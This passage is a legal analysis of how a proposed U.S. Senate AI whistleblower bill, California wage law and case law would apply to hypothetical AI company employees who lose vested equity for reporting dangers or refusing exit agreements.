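The engineer has the strongest case. If she reasonably believed she was reporting an AI violation or a security vulnerability, her letter was a protected disclosure, and the company took $2 million from her because of it. Her vested units are a benefit of "post-employment" on any sensible reading. The company would reply that she broke her agreement, but section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate bill would prevent the agreement from waiving her protection. A clause giving the company "absolute discretion" over her units would fail for the same reason if the company used that discretion to punish her.

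If the company let her keep her units but excluded her from the next tender offer, she would have a similar claim that was harder to prove. She might not learn about the offer until it was over, and her loss would be uncertain because she would still own units that might rise in value.

The holding company complicates her case slightly. It would cancel the units, but she never worked for it, so it probably would not be her employer under section 2(8). Her claim would be against the developer, for retaliating "indirectly" through a company it controlled. A document like the one Altman signed for OpenAI's holding company would help her prove that control. The non-waiver clause would still apply, because it covers "any contract", including one with a holding company.

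If her letter told the committee only about the exit agreement, and not about a danger, the company could also argue that a harsh contract is not an AI violation. She might answer that the agreement broke the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule against impeding reports, and that this was a federal violation "committed during" the development of AI. The bill's wording supports her, although a court might require a closer connection to AI.

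#### The analyst who talks to a newspaper

The bill would not help the analyst, even if everything he told the newspaper was true and the danger was serious, because a newspaper is not a listed recipient.

He might do better under state contract law. California courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that fixes an unreasonable sum for a breach, and $2 million for one interview bears no obvious relation to the harm it caused. But holding companies often choose Delaware law, which is less favorable to him. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), former partners of a financial firm lost deferred payments because they had joined competitors. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the forfeiture without asking whether it was reasonable, because the partners had agreed to be paid only if they did not compete. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the court applied the same approach to a company's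 stock awards. An AI company could argue that the analyst had likewise agreed to keep his units only if he stayed silent.

#### The tester who had already warned her manager

The tester made a protected disclosure before she left, but she would still have to show that it contributed to how the company treated her. If every departing employee receives the same papers, the company has a good defense. OpenAI's provision dated from 2019, so someone who raised a concern in 2024 could not easily have argued that her report led to the wording.

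Her case would be much stronger if the company had treated her worse than others, for example by giving her seven days when its own documents allowed 60, refusing her an extension it had given to colleagues, or cancelling her units when it usually ignored a refusal to sign. Any of these would suggest that her warning had influenced the decision. Gitau and colleagues propose a presumption that would also help her. If the company took any prohibited action within 90 days of her report, it would have to show that the report was not the reason.

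In *Goldsmith v. Bagby Elevator* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a jury's verdict that an employer retaliated against Goldsmith by firing him for refusing to sign an arbitration agreement. The agreement would have covered his pending discrimination charge, and he refused to sign unless the company excluded it. The tester could make a similar argument if she lost her units for refusing to release a claim about her own report.

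If an employee signed the agreement, the company would argue that she had released any claim for past retaliation. As in any settlement, a court would probably ask whether she had agreed knowingly and received something of value in return. OpenAI's old terms are weak on the second point, because a company normally gives nothing of value by promising to hand over what it already owes. The company would have to argue that she did not fully own the units until she signed.

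A seven-day deadline would also count against the company, though less decisively. It would normally meet California's requirement that most employers give workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. But federal law requires that workers aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider a release of age discrimination claims for it to be valid. A company that gave the tester much less time than that to consider a $2 million decision would struggle to show that she had understood it.

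#### The researcher who refuses to sign

The researcher's case is the closest to Kokotajlo's, as far as the public record shows, and she would gain the least from the bill. Section 3(a) does not protect refusing to sign a contract. The company has taken $2 million from her, but not because she reported anything.

If she had something to report, she could write to a Senate committee before the deadline. Her letter would be protected, but the company could still say it cancelled her units because she refused to sign. Evidence that the same consequence was "true for everyone", as OpenAI's representative put it, would help the company prove that it would have cancelled them without the letter. Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting people who refuse orders they reasonably believe would make them break the law. This would not obviously help her either, since signing a restrictive contract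 is not normally illegal for the person who signs.

Her best argument depends on the word "altered" in section 3(c). The exit papers, as written, would have stopped her from reporting dangers to Congress, and the company made her $2 million in units depend on signing them. Having to give up $2 million to keep the right to report arguably altered that right, which section 3(c) would not allow a contract to do.

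The company would reply that the researcher still has every right the bill gives her, since she can write to Congress and the company cannot punish her for it. Section 3(c) would also have made the ban on such reports unenforceable, so she could have signed, kept her units and written to Congress anyway. In the company's view, refusing gained her only the freedom to criticise it in public, which the bill does not protect. This reply fits Kokotajlo's case quite well, since Time reports that he prioritised his "freedom to speak up".

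The case law is divided. In *EEOC v. Allstate* (2015), Allstate ended the employment of thousands of insurance agents and let them continue as independent contractors only if they released their discrimination claims. The Third Circuit held that this was lawful and that refusing to sign was not protected opposition to discrimination. The researcher could argue that her case is different because Allstate offered the agents something they were not otherwise entitled to, while her company offered her only her own property.

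The California case *D'Sa v. Playhut* (2000) supports her more directly. A company fired a designer for refusing to sign an agreement that contained an unenforceable ban on working for competitors. The court held that the company could not make his job depend on signing it, even though a judge could have removed the invalid term later. The same reasoning suggests that the researcher should not lose her units for refusing to sign a partly void agreement.

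Even if a court accepted this argument, the researcher could not take it to the Labor Department, because section 3(b) covers only violations of section 3(a). She would have to sue for her units under state contract law and use section 3(c) to answer the company's claim that they had lapsed. A judge might then strike the ban on reporting to Congress from the agreement and decide that she should have signed the rest, so she would probably lose if she relied on the bill alone.

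Congress could add to section 3(a) a ban on making vested pay depend on signing an agreement that restricts protected reports. A company could still avoid the ban by adding an exception for reports to Congress and regulators while keeping the employee's promise not to criticise the company in public. To protect people who refuse to sign, as Kokotajlo did, Congress would have to bar companies from making vested pay depend on any new promise.

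### What California wage law already offered

California came close to such a rule before 2024, because its wage law protects workers whether or not they have reported anything. The state's Labor Code requires employers to pay all earned wages immediately upon dismissal, and within 72 hours of a resignation without notice. Employers may not take back wages they have paid, and a private agreement cannot override these rules. Section 206.5 also forbids employers to require a release in return for wages they owe, and makes any such release void. If OpenAI's vested units were wages, its old terms were probably unlawful in California.

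The California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009) gives some support to the view that employee equity counts as wages. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his pay in discounted company shares that would vest after two years. He resigned before then and lost both the shares and the pay he had used to buy them. The court agreed that the shares were wages and listed profit-sharing plans as another form of wages. Schachter still lost because he had agreed to earn the shares by staying for two years and had not done so.

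The researcher did stay long enough for her units to vest. The company could argue that signing a release was one more condition of earning them. She would answer that Schachter was required to keep working, while she was required to give up legal rights, which section 206.5 forbids an employer to demand in return for wages.

The case that best supports the company is the California Court of Appeal's *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024). Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a mobile gaming company, in 2015 with a $160,000 salary and options to buy its shares at a fixed low price. He later accepted a temporary pay cut in return for more options. In January 2018, days after he asked for a promotion and a raise, Skillz searched his email and found that he had forwarded a confidential report to his personal account. It fired him the same day without hearing his side and declared that he had lost all his options,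 including more than 60,000 that had vested.

Shah sued, and a jury found that Skillz had broken its contracts with him. But the court held that stock options are not wages under the Labor Code. CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024) explains that the code defines wages as "amounts" for work, and an option is a contractual right to buy shares, not an amount of money. Shah therefore could not pursue the claims that might have brought him punitive damages and lawyers' fees. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, the court distinguished his case from Schachter's, which concerned restricted stock.

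OpenAI's units fall between the two. Gitau and colleagues describe them as "profit participation units", which sound more like profit-sharing than an option to buy shares. But holders could cash them out only when the company allowed a sale, so a court might not regard them as an "amount" either. The restricted stock units that OpenAI also uses are closer to Schachter's shares. OpenAI withdrew its terms before any court ruled on the question.

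### Does equity count as back pay?

For the engineer, and perhaps the tester, the bill provides remedies that include twice the "back pay otherwise owed" and compensatory damages, but it does not mention equity.

Suppose a company fires an employee because she reported a danger. By the time she wins, she has lost $450,000 in salary and $900,000 of equity. Leaving out interest and lawyers' fees, there are three possible results:

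| How the court treats the equity | Salary | Equity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $900,000 | $0 | $0.9 million |
| Pays it once, as compensatory damages | $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Doubles it, as back pay | $900,000 | $1,800,000 | $2.7 million |

A court would probably award something for lost equity, because the bill requires compensatory damages and the loss is real. It would be harder to decide whether to award the equity's value once or twice.

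An employer would argue that "pay" means money. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that stock options were not "money remuneration" under a railway tax law. The employer could also argue that Congress meant "pay" more narrowly than "any compensation", the broader term in the bill's definition of an employer. It might also cite *Shah*, which Gitau and colleagues mention as a reason for doubt, but that case interpreted one definition in a state code and did not decide what back pay means in a federal whistleblower law.

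The worker would reply that courts usually treat back pay in federal employment cases as including benefits as well as salary. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Tenth Circuit let a dismissed manager recover lost gains on stock options. The phrase "otherwise owed" also helps her, because an employer can owe shares as well as money.

A fired whistleblower's remedy for lost equity may depend on whether the equity had vested. Back pay normally replaces what she would have earned between her dismissal and the judgment, including equity that would have vested in that time. Suppose she had a $1.2 million grant that vested evenly over four years, and the company fired her after one year. If she won two years later, she would have missed $600,000 of vesting, which a court could double to $1.2 million. The last $300,000 would vest in the fourth year if she got her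 job back.

Equity that had already vested when she left fits the phrase less well. She earned it before the retaliation, so taking it away is more like taking her property than withholding her pay. A court might order the company to return the equity or pay her its value, but it would have less reason to double that amount.

Whether equity counts as back pay matters most to someone like the engineer, who resigned and lost her units later. She has no lost salary to double. She would recover $2 million if the court returned her units or paid their value, and $4 million if it treated them as back pay. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that double back pay serves a similar purpose to punitive damages, which the bill lacks. For a person who resigned, it would serve that purpose only if equity counted as back pay. Otherwise a company that cancelled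 her units would risk little more than having to return them and pay her lawyers.

#### Naming equity in the bill

Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include "benefits such as, but not limited to, equity or equity-like compensation". This would clearly double the equity that a fired employee would have earned before the judgment. It would probably also double the engineer's $2 million, although the company could still argue that units she earned before she resigned were not "back" pay. Congress could remove that doubt by referring to "vested or unvested" equity.

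They argue that without such wording the remedy might cover only 20% to 30% of a worker's real loss. That would be true in some cases but not in most ordinary ones. At Anthropic's reported proportions of cash and equity, twice a year's cash pay would equal 86% to 112% of that year's total pay. Double salary would cover as little as 20% to 30% of the loss only if the lost equity were worth roughly six to nine times the lost salary. This could happen to an early employee whose shares had risen sharply, or to someone whose vested equity the company had also cancelled. Such people are often senior and likely to know the most about the company's decisions.

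Their argument about deterrence is less convincing. They note that a $600,000 payment means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, but the $2.7 million in the example would still be less than 0.05% of that. Doubling equity would matter more to the worker deciding whether to take the risk than to the company. They also suggest accelerated vesting, which would give a successful whistleblower equity she had not yet earned. This could encourage reports, as the SEC's rewards do, but it would pay her for years she had not worked.

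#### What is private equity worth?

The proposed wording does not say how to value shares that nobody can freely sell, and *Shah* is more useful on this point. Skillz argued that the court should value Shah's options as of the day the company dismissed him in January 2018. The first private sale it arranged, late that year, was at 96 cents a share. When the company went public in December 2020, its shares opened at $17.89. The Court of Appeal allowed the jury to use prices after the listing, partly because the shares had no reasonably available market when Skillz broke the contract.

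The jury awarded Shah more than $11.5 million, which the trial judge reduced to about $4.4 million. Shah accepted the reduction to avoid a new trial. The Court of Appeal held that the judge had wrongly excluded about $2.3 million for some of the options, which would bring the total to about $6.7 million. Shah recovered millions of dollars for his lost options even though they were not wages.

A later valuation date could also hurt the worker. Ho thought OpenAI's value could plausibly fall by half after it went public. If the engineer's $2 million of units fell to $1 million before she won her case, getting them back would leave her with half the value the company had taken. If she had still owned them, she might have sold them in a tender offer. A judge could make up the difference under the power to order "any other appropriate remedy", but the engineer would have to prove that she would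 have sold. Congress could avoid that dispute by letting a successful whistleblower choose between getting her equity back and receiving its value on the day the company took it.
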